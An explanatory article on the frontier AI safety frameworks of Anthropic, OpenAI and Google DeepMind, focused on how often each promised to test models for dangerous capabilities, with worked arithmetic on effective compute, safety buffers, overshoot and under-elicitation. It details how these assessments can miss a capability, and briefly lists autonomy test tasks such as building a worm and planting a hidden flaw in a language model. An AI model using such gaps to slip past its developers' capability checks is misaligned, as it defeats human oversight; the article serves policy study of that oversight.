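# How often Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised to assess their models for dangerous capabilities

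## Safety frameworks, effective compute and the gap between assessments

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December of that year, and Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, in May 2024. At some point, all three companies also said they would test a model again once it had grown by a set factor since the last round of tests. OpenAI chose a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a limit in months. In later versions, the companies reworded, loosened or dropped these clauses.

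### Frameworks and thresholds

The idea of such a policy came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' early review of the Anthropic and OpenAI documents, METR helped Anthropic write its first version and described the general scheme in a blog post a few days after Anthropic's release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve had done so by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve policies covered the timing or frequency of tests.

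Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal only with very large-scale harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. The Federation of American Scientists thought they were worth encouraging, but warned that their success depended on how faithfully each developer kept to their spirit and that they could not replace public policy. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

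The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Google DeepMind calls it a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI has had two thresholds since 2025, "High" and "Critical". A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. For biological weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold in its 2025 policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI's High threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did.

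These thresholds describe what could happen in the world, and no test measures them directly. They also use vague terms, such as "significant" help. The Federation of American Scientists objected to this vagueness in Anthropic's first policy, whose threshold depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. It pointed out that a developer facing expensive safeguards has a reason to interpret such words in its own favor. An assessment therefore consists of a round of tests and an analysis of the scores to judge whether the model has the capability or is close to having it.

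### Why there are gaps

Assessments are slow, although a company could in principle test a model continuously as it trains. A framework covers several kinds of risk, and for just one of them Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was poor, or because it was trained to decline such requests. OpenAI therefore promised in 2023 to test the "worst known case" in each area of risk. It would test the base model with specially written prompts. It would also test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, each of which needs its own small project of further training on a narrow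 set of examples.

A very short interval between assessments could also make each one more likely to miss what the model can do, because teams would have to hurry. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation. It also acknowledges that some tests had lacked basic techniques.

Developers also increase model size in discrete steps, training a model of a chosen size over weeks or months and later training a bigger one. Between the two, there is often nothing to test except checkpoints, the saved copies of a model partway through training. If the next model is many times larger than the last, the developer can keep a promise to test at every modest step of growth only by testing those checkpoints, before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists.

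Each framework needs an assessment interval, the amount of growth or time after which another assessment is due. The obvious measure of growth is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The Federation of American Scientists cited an analysis in which training compute had doubled about every six months since 2015 while scores on standard tests rose steadily. At that pace, training compute quadruples in a year. But the federation cautioned that the link between a model's size and its abilities remains uncertain, and that a smaller model with better abilities would not be very surprising.

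### Effective compute

Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra training compute. A raw count of calculations leaves out these improvements, which are a large source of progress.

Suppose a developer needed 100 units of compute last year to reach a certain result, and a new method reaches it with 50. If the developer now uses 100 units with the new method, the run is equivalent to 200 of last year's units, so effective compute has doubled with no increase in actual compute. One of the examples of "critical" model autonomy in OpenAI's 2023 framework is a model that can find and validate a twofold efficiency improvement like this one by itself.

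As a formula,

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

and since the two terms multiply, so do their rates of growth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a worked case in a footnote. If compute grows threefold and efficiency also grows threefold, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Twice that rate of progress means two such periods packed into one, and the result is 81-fold growth (9 × 9), where a reader might have guessed eighteenfold. An interval stated as a factor works the same way. It marks a proportional step, so that the same clause allows a large model a far greater absolute increase than a small one.

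The Federation of American Scientists suggested using the same idea to decide which companies need a framework at all. Its proposed threshold was 10^26 calculations, "adjusted for compute efficiency gains" since October 2023. If methods became twice as efficient as they were that month, a training run half as large would reach the threshold.

A developer can count the calculations in a training run fairly exactly, but it can only estimate the efficiency of its training methods. The estimate depends on the result chosen for the comparison, because a method that halves the compute needed to predict ordinary text may save more or less than that for programming or biology. Outsiders rarely have the data to make the estimate. When a company promises to test its models after effective compute grows by a given amount, the company itself works out whether that growth has happened.

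### Gains after pretraining

Effective compute is clearest for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Much of what a model can do comes from post-training enhancements, the gains that developers or users make later through fine-tuning, prompting, tools or agent software (programs that let a model take many steps on its own towards a goal).

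Some of these techniques require almost no resources. Two of those missing from some of Anthropic's earlier tests were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester draws several answers and keeps the best. If a model gets a task right one time in ten, best-of-N with ten attempts raises its success rate to about 65 percent, provided the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a right answer. The pretraining compute stays the same.

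Reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, is now a large undertaking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused it for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI did this in response to a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. An assessment interval based only on pretraining would miss all of the growth that worried OpenAI.

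This is why some interval clauses include a time clause, which calls for a new assessment after a set number of months, regardless of how much compute has grown. Time is a crude proxy for progress, since a few months may bring a much better agent program or nothing of note. But unlike effective compute, anyone can check how much time has passed.

### Overshoot and the safety buffer

Any interval between assessments allows overshoot, where a model passes a capability threshold without anyone noticing. If a model tests just below the threshold and the developer keeps training it, it may cross soon afterwards, well before the next assessment. Until then, the company holds, and perhaps sells, a model for which its own framework requires stronger protection against theft and misuse.

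The remedy is to set the tests to give a warning before a model reaches the threshold. The safety buffer is the distance between the warning point and the threshold, measured in effective compute or time. It must be at least as wide as the interval between assessments, so that a model that only just avoids triggering the warning can grow by one whole interval and still be below the threshold at the next assessment. Any extra width allows for the weeks the assessment takes, errors in the assessment, and the time needed to prepare safeguards.

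With a wider buffer, tests also flag models that are far from dangerous, and the company must then either install expensive safeguards early or explain why it has not. A developer can avoid some of this by testing more often, which allows a narrower buffer. Interval and buffer therefore have to be judged together, because a long interval with a wide buffer may protect as well as a short interval with a narrow one.

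The scheme is weakest in its assumption that someone can measure the buffer. To turn a test score into a distance from the threshold, testers have to forecast what a model trained with several times more effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not make such forecasts confidently with its techniques and that in one area of risk it had fallen back on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The argument depends on that smoothness, because a sudden jump in ability can take a model past both the alarm point and the threshold within one interval between assessments, in which case the buffer gives no protection.

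Post-training enhancements also reduce the buffer. Careful elicitation limits this effect, because when a model is tested with the best known prompts and tools, the only remaining concern is enhancements developed after the test, which a time clause is meant to cover.

### The parts of an interval clause

How much an interval clause demands of a company depends partly on how large an increase in compute triggers a new assessment. People quote the size of that increase, but it means little without the starting point, which is normally the last model assessed. The demands also depend on any time limit and on whether the clause covers every model in training, only the most capable, or only those the company intends to release. A narrow clause can exclude a powerful model that the company uses internally.

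A company that fails to test at a given point has broken its policy if it wrote that it "will" test then, but not if it wrote that it "aims to". Anthropic could list its three-day delay as a shortfall only because it had committed to a fixed interval.

The remaining features are the buffer and the consequence of a positive result. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tied consequences to a four-step scale of risk. It would release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Without such a rule, an assessment that finds a dangerous capability does not oblige the company to act.

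### Versions of the three frameworks

Anthropic has revised its framework most often, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the newest in early December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The dates for Google DeepMind come from its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has published a beta of its framework and a version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in August 2026 it announced that it would develop the framework further. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026, covers legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

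- 19 September 2023: Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta)
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic, version 2.0
- 4 February 2025: Google DeepMind, version 2.0
- 31 March 2025: Anthropic, version 2.1
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI, version 2
- 14 May 2025: Anthropic, version 2.2
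- 22 September 2025: Google DeepMind, version 3.0
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic, version 3.0
- 2 April 2026: Anthropic, version 3.1
- 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind, version 3.1
- 29 April 2026: Anthropic, version 3.2
- 26 May 2026: Anthropic, version 3.3
- 8 July 2026: Anthropic, version 3.4

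## Anthropic in 2023: every fourfold increase and every three months

Anthropic published the first of the interval clauses in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. Level 1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at Level 2, among models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would belong at Level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own.

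Each level had its own rules on security and release. Anthropic had to guard a Level 3 model well enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal it, and that a foreign state could do so only at significant expense. It wanted this security in place before it trained such a model, so it needed warning that one was coming. The policy's Evaluation Protocol described how Anthropic planned to get that warning.

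### The two triggers

Anthropic promised to test its models for the abilities of the next level "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It also promised to test them every three months, to track improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques. Either condition alone required a test. Anthropic wrote that it "will" conduct these assessments, and it made no exception for small models or for models it did not plan to release. It did not explain why it chose a factor of four or say what starting point the increase was measured from, though the last model assessed is the natural one.

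That November, Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasons for regular tests in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said that AI models improved predictably overall, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might suddenly be able to fire a rocket booster. Testing at intervals as compute increased, he said, would keep Anthropic from unknowingly creating a dangerous ability.

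Amodei also said that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year. If effective compute grew steadily at that rate, it would increase about 1.7 times in three months and fourfold in eight. The three-month trigger, which Anthropic missed by three days in 2024, would therefore come up twice before the fourfold one, making it the stricter of the two. If better training methods also doubled efficiency every year, effective compute would grow sixteenfold a year, and a fourfold increase would take six months, still twice the time limit.

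During a single large training run, the compute trigger can apply well before three months have passed. Suppose that a run lasts 100 days, uses compute at a constant rate, and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model assessed. The compute trigger applies on day 25, when the run reaches four times that model's effective compute, and again on day 100, when it reaches sixteen times. With the three-month trigger alone, Anthropic could have continued the run without an assessment until about day 90, when the model would have had more than fourteen times the effective compute of the last one assessed.

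Without the words "including if this occurs mid-training", Anthropic could have argued that a model does not exist until its training is complete. Testing during training is difficult, however, because a half-trained model has not been through the later stages of fine-tuning, so its test results may understate its capabilities. Anthropic also warned that performance might not rise in proportion to compute partway through a run. It promised to fine-tune partly trained models for testing, and expected to adjust its methods with experience, for instance by giving the models easier tasks. At higher safety levels, it thought it might have to do the full fine-tuning each time.

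### Reading effective compute from test loss

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model if pretraining and fine-tuning techniques had never improved. It would estimate this by tracking how capabilities scale, using, for example, cross-entropy loss on a test set.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, measured on text it did not see in training. A perfect predictor would score zero. As developers increase training compute, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A developer can therefore draw the curve for models trained with an old method, measure a new model's loss, and read off how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss.

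If the curve for the old method has the form

loss = *a* × compute^(−*b*)

then a new model with loss *L* has an effective compute of (*a*/*L*)^(1/*b*). Take *b* = 0.05 as an illustration. A fourfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by only about 7 percent, and an error of 1 percent in the loss shifts the estimate of effective compute by about a fifth. Small differences in how a company measures loss could bring an assessment forward or put it off. Anthropic did not specify a test set or a reference model in version 1.0, so nobody outside the company could have repeated the calculation.

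Test loss suits a trigger in some ways, because it takes little compute to measure at any point in a run and changes smoothly enough for a company to see a fourfold step approaching. But it mostly measures pretraining. Anthropic's definition of effective compute included progress in fine-tuning, and test loss, the measure it suggested, would pick up little of that. The three-month trigger had to cover the fine-tuning progress that test loss missed.

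### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. It noted that this was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could safely continue during testing.

Let *T* be the effective compute at which a model reaches the capability threshold. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should raise the alarm at *T*/6. The worst case is a model that Anthropic assesses just below that point, because it passes, and the compute trigger does not apply again until it has grown fourfold:

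4 × *T*/6 = 0.67*T*

At 0.67*T* the model is well past the alarm point, so the tests should now give a positive result. The model can still grow by a factor of *T*/0.67*T* = 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. This factor is the buffer divided by the interval. With a buffer of four, the factor would have been 1, and the model would have been at the threshold when testing began.

How long a factor of 1.5 lasts depends on how fast the developer adds compute. At Amodei's rate of eightfold a year, it lasts about ten weeks. In the 100-day run described above, if the last model assessed was just below the alarm, the new one gets to 0.67*T* on day 25 and reaches *T* in the second half of day 37. The testers would have twelve and a half days to fine-tune the model, run the tests and study the results for every kind of risk in the policy. Anthropic itself said serious assessments could be very time-consuming.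 It could have stopped the run while it waited, but the extra width was meant to make that unnecessary.

The buffer also gives the testers few chances to detect dangerous capabilities. It spans a sixfold increase in compute, and the compute trigger requires an assessment at every fourfold increase, so at least one assessment falls between the alarm point and the threshold. A second does so only if the first takes place before compute reaches 1.5 times its level at the alarm point. Otherwise, after a single false negative, the model can cross the threshold before the compute trigger applies again.

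This may be part of why Anthropic left room to tighten the scheme. It wrote that higher safety levels, with their greater risks, might warrant an assessment at every twofold increase in effective compute. With the same sixfold buffer, Anthropic would next test a model just below the alarm at 0.33*T*, when it could still grow threefold before reaching the threshold, and there would always be at least two assessments before that point. Anthropic also suggested a more conservative buffer, to allow for the pace of progress in post-training and in the techniques testers use to bring out a model's abilities.

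### What the calculation takes for granted

This arithmetic assumes that the tests raise the alarm at *T*/6. If they are less sensitive than Anthropic intended, the margin disappears quickly.

| Where the tests really raise the alarm | Next assessment of a model just below it | Room left to grow |
|---|---|---|
| *T*/6 | 0.67*T* | 1.5 times |
| *T*/5 | 0.8*T* | 1.25 times |
| *T*/4 | *T* | none |
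| *T*/3 | 1.33*T* | already past the threshold |

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic listed five tasks to test for signs that a model could survive on its own. They included building a simple worm that spreads between undefended computers and adding a hidden flaw to an open-source language model. Each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model had ten tries at each task, with about $1,000 of computing per try, and passed if it succeeded at least once. Passing at least half of the tasks, meaning three of the five, counted as a warning sign.

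Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50 percent mark to implement the safety buffer. It did not show that a model passing half of these tasks would need six times more effective compute to reach Level 3, and it is hard to see how it could have done so in 2023. Chance also affects the result. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each try would still fail all ten tries at a given task about 35 percent of the time, if the tries are independent. It would pass fewer than three of the five tasks, and so not set off the alarm, nearly one time in four. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to improve them. METR later cited them as example task specifications for people writing their own tests, but added that an ideal specification would have a little more detail.

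Poor elicitation would also raise the alarm point. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put an upper limit on a generative model's capabilities, and promised to test with close to the best techniques it had. It also promised to guard against false negatives from models that refuse dangerous requests because of their safety training. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) made the same point in *Responsible Scaling*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They cited an experiment in which researchers got better answers by offering a model a $300,000 tip. If a trick like that improves a model more than a 1.5-fold increase in compute would, and the testers do not know about it, the whole margin is gone.

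The calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities grow gradually with compute. If an ability were absent at 0.67*T* and fully present at *T*, a model could pass its assessment at 0.67*T* and not reach the next one triggered by compute until 2.67*T*, far beyond the threshold. This is hard to rule out, given Amodei's remark about the difficulty of predicting specific skills. Anthropic's main protection was its choice of tasks, which were meant to be easier than the ability it feared and to be mastered earlier. The theory was that a model learns to build a crude worm before it learns to survive on the open internet. That order seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how much compute separates the two abilities.

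Testers would need a continuous measure of danger to express the distance as a number. METR (2024) wrote that a good continuous measure would help describe the safety buffer, but that one is hard to build because researchers do not know exactly which abilities an attack would require or how the world would respond. Legal, ethical and financial limits also keep them from simulating an attack realistically.

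The remaining difficulty is that a model can improve after pretraining. Anthropic partly addressed this by defining Level 3 to include any model that could reach the dangerous level with further post-training costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what somebody could add for less than $1 million. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on training the model to refuse, because someone who stole the model could undo that training within the same budget.

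The 1 percent rule covers only the techniques that testers know about on the day of the test. If somebody soon afterwards writes agent software worth a doubling of effective compute, a model that was just below the alarm will have the abilities of one at 0.33*T*, and of one at 1.33*T* after fourfold growth in pretraining. Anthropic would test sooner if it counted the software as growth in effective compute, but test loss would not reveal the gain. The three-month trigger limits how long the gain could go unnoticed. At a steady eightfold a year, pretraining adds only a factor of 1.7 in three months, so the test would come well before the model reached *T*, but the trigger helps much less in the middle of a large run.

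### After a positive result

Anthropic described in some detail what it would do if a test suggested that a model had dangerous capabilities. If it already had the next level's containment measures (chiefly security against model theft), it would activate them and continue training. If it did not, it would pause training before analysing the model thoroughly, so it could not keep training while it debated whether the result was genuine.

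The analysis could lead to several outcomes:

- *A false alarm.* If the test proved too cautious, with a buffer of more than six times, and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- *A model close to the next level.* Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
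- *A model already past the threshold.* Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at once. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet immediately to decide whether the danger justified deleting them. After a detailed review of what went wrong, the company would change the policy, for example by testing more often.
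- *A released model that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown.* Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually spare it from having to withdraw the model altogether.

In setting a procedure for a model past the threshold, Anthropic admitted that overshoot could happen despite the buffer. The procedure for a false alarm deserves more suspicion, because a company with an expensive run on hold has every reason to conclude that its test was too cautious. To reach that conclusion, it must also estimate the distance that nobody knew how to measure. There were some checks on this. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also promised to manage its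 finances so that it could afford a pause, and to forecast each model's abilities before training it, though it described the forecasts as information for its executives and board and did not treat them as commitments.

A later comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a forum post of the company's announcement, pointed out that Anthropic could revise the policy to require weaker safeguards, so it was bound to pause only until it changed the rules. The commenter did not expect the company to stay paused until its safeguards were sufficient. Version 1.0 explicitly stated one exception. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in consultation with governments.

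### ARC Evals and the first readers

ARC Evals, now METR, was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, it credited the group with originating the idea and called its expertise instrumental in designing the evaluation procedures. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, said the group had helped draft the rules on elicitation, including counting one success in ten as a pass, spending about $1,000 on computing per task, and first fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. In these accounts, neither Anthropic nor Barnes said who chose the fourfold interval or the sixfold buffer.

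METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own description of the general scheme, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy. The post lists what a good policy should contain, including a procedure for catching early signs of danger promptly. It gives no figure for "promptly", and it includes how often to run tests among the many details that still had to be settled before such tests could become general rules. It counts improvements in tools, prompting and fine-tuning as "scaling", which fits well with Anthropic's decision to have a time clause as well as a compute trigger. The group acknowledged that the whole approach had a weak point, because the science of these tests was very new and nobody could be sure of building ones that would reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

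Christiano judged the policy favourably overall that autumn in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Christiano thought it "well over 90%" likely that the test results which would move Anthropic to Level 3 would come before an irreversible catastrophe, but called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted ones with a clearer relationship to risk. In the discussion under the piece, Christiano added that there was a small but real risk even below Level 3. A safety buffer does not address that risk, and Christiano would have preferred a lower threshold or stricter protections.

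Christiano had helped to invent the framework and was one of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had to consult about changes. Barnes, who also had a stake in the policy, largely agreed with Christiano's assessment but raised the most pointed question about the interval. Barnes invited, but did not personally make, the argument that intervals of four times in effective compute are too large and that a developer "could blow past the intended capability limits", listing it among the kinds of criticism that would be most welcome.

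The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which did not help write the policy, compared version 1.0 with the British government's guidance for AI companies. Anderson-Samways and colleagues judged the monitoring during training to be "decently strong". They were less satisfied with the monitoring of models after release, where they found little beyond automated detection of harmful use. But they described the compute trigger as a fourfold increase in "computing power", which makes the requirement sound weaker than it was. Under Anthropic's wording, a developer that doubled both its compute and the efficiency of its methods would have had to run an assessment. Under the reviewers' description it would not, because its computing power would only have doubled.

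## Anthropic in 2024 and 2025: from three months to six

Anthropic replaced its first policy after thirteen months. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold step in effective compute but raised the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety buffer and introduced a quick preliminary check to decide whether a model needed the full tests.

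Version 2.0 also changed the meaning of an AI Safety Level (ASL), from a class of models in version 1.0 to a set of safeguards, called a standard. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were under the ASL-2 Standard, and the company tested them to find out whether those safeguards were still enough.

### The preliminary check

Anthropic wrote that it would "routinely" test its models, beginning with a preliminary assessment of new and existing models "as needed". This had to establish whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's new name for the full round of tests. A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

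- Automated tests in areas relevant to the risks showed a gain of fourfold or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the six-month interval in calendar time because it had no metric for how much these methods, which included better prompting and agent software, added to a model's abilities. It called finding such a metric an ongoing area of research.

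A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided that a comprehensive assessment was warranted. Nothing in the policy let the officer cancel an assessment that was due. But where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive, and the wording of the preliminary check left much open to interpretation.

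### Measuring the fourfold step

In 2023 Anthropic had suggested reading effective compute from a model's loss on a test set. Anthropic now tied the measure to tasks that bear on the dangers. An increase of *K* in effective compute meant that a pretrained model had improved on the relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would have if Anthropic had trained it with *K* times the compute. If *P*(*C*) is the performance that the baseline's training method reaches with compute *C*, and the baseline itself used *C*₀, then *K* is the number for which

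*P*(*K* × *C*₀) = the new model's performance

and a comprehensive assessment is due when *K* reaches 4.

Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science. The choice of weights can determine whether an assessment is due. Suppose a new model codes as well as the baseline would with six times the compute, but is only as good at science as the baseline would be with twice the compute. If performance in both subjects rises at the same rate with the logarithm of compute, equal weights give √(6 × 2), or about 3.5, and no assessment is due. If coding counts twice as much as science, the result is about 4.2, and an assessment is due.

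The new measure suits the policy better than loss on ordinary text, which can improve without much change in what a model knows about pathogens. But it is no easier for outsiders to check, because the policy omits the weights, the full list of datasets and the baseline. Anthropic described the measurement as an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

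The definition also became narrower. The 2023 version included progress in fine-tuning, while the new one referred to a pretrained model. If Anthropic made a model much better through reinforcement learning alone, the fourfold condition might not capture the gain. A comprehensive assessment would then depend on the six-month condition or the officer.

### How small upgrades add up

Both conditions compared a model with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, which could be several releases old. Suppose the company assesses a model and then releases a series of upgrades, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The first upgrade has 1.5 times the effective compute of the assessed model, the second 2.25 times, the third 3.4 times and the fourth 5.1 times. Only the fourth requires a comprehensive assessment, and later models are then compared with that one. If Anthropic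 had compared each upgrade with the one before, the increase would always have been 1.5-fold, and the company could have gone on indefinitely without a full assessment.

The six-month condition can apply before the compute condition. If Anthropic upgrades a model every two months, it has to assess the third upgrade, at six months, although effective compute has grown only 3.4-fold. If it upgrades the model every month, the compute condition applies first, at the fourth upgrade, after four months.

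Anthropic's own figures suggest that the two conditions would be met at about the same time. To define a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It reached this figure by multiplying yearly growth factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements, the last of which was an informal guess. Only the first two factors count towards the fourfold condition. Together they come to nearly twelvefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes just under seven months. A developer whose effective compute grew at this average pace would therefore meet the six-month condition about three weeks before the fourfold one.

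### The comprehensive assessment

When a model needed a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible post-training techniques. It defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group. It left some margin because someone might steal the model in the months after the tests or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, but it admitted that these future effects were very hard to estimate.

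The company had to make a convincing case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed for such misuse, and it had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful enough results from the model. It ran these tests on versions without safety training, because that training can hide what a model can do. It also had to forecast how the results might change before the next round.

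Anthropic wrote that the testing and the decision "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model becoming notably more capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case that the model was below the threshold was good enough. If it was not, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. It expected there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule the danger out.

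Under a footnote, if a model tested just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than "the default 4x" until the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Suppose a model has half the effective compute it would need to reach the threshold. A fourfold increase would take it to twice the threshold, while a 1.5-fold limit would stop it at three quarters. The provision is sensible but optional, since the officer "may" use it. It also requires some idea of how far away the threshold is, which Anthropic had just conceded it could not estimate with confidence.

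### The first year's shortfalls

Anthropic published the new policy with the results of its first review of how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) counts the three-day delay among several "procedural issues". Anthropic listed three other shortfalls on its policy page. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though version 1.0 could be read as requiring an update. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one domain, which it did not name, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

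The three-day delay matters least. The missing elicitation techniques are more serious, because an assessment that understates a model's abilities gives little protection even if it is on time. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, noted that its internal report had disclosed the gaps, and said it was now tracking them systematically.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Stein-Perlman, who was comparing AI companies' safety commitments, quoted an earlier Anthropic report on Claude 3, in which the company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the new policy wrote in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds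 that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. Stein-Perlman had said much the same about the last round of tests.

The employee's version is more convincing than the official one, but it depends on the models having been far from the thresholds. That argument becomes harder to make as models approach a threshold, which is when poor elicitation does the most harm.

### The case for six months

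Anthropic presented the longer interval as a way to improve its testing, not as a relaxation. It wrote that a three-month cycle had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. On its policy page, it added that six months would help it avoid rushed work.

This is plausible. If a comprehensive assessment takes about a month, a team on a three-month cycle spends four months a year on assessments, and a team on a six-month cycle spends two. The longer cycle gives the same people two more months a year to build better tests. Anthropic's tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, so that time could easily be more useful than two extra rounds with the old methods.

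The longer interval also gives models more time to improve between rounds. At Anthropic's figure of 35-fold a year, effective compute including post-training grows about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. Anthropic could have limited the growth between tests by running its existing tests in a short round every quarter and a thorough round twice a year. The preliminary check looks a little like this, but Anthropic set no schedule for it, and it measured general progress in risk-relevant subjects rather than whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

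### Forecasts in place of the buffer

Anthropic said it gave up the sixfold buffer because specific methods could become outdated as research moved on, and because the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer a model needed. It still described such predictions as an aspirational goal. When it dropped the buffer, Anthropic also replaced the rule about post-training worth 1 percent of a model's training cost with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of a real attacker.

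Anthropic replaced the buffer with forecasts, which formed the last part of a comprehensive assessment. It would estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. It called these estimates informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that it could not yet do so in 2024.

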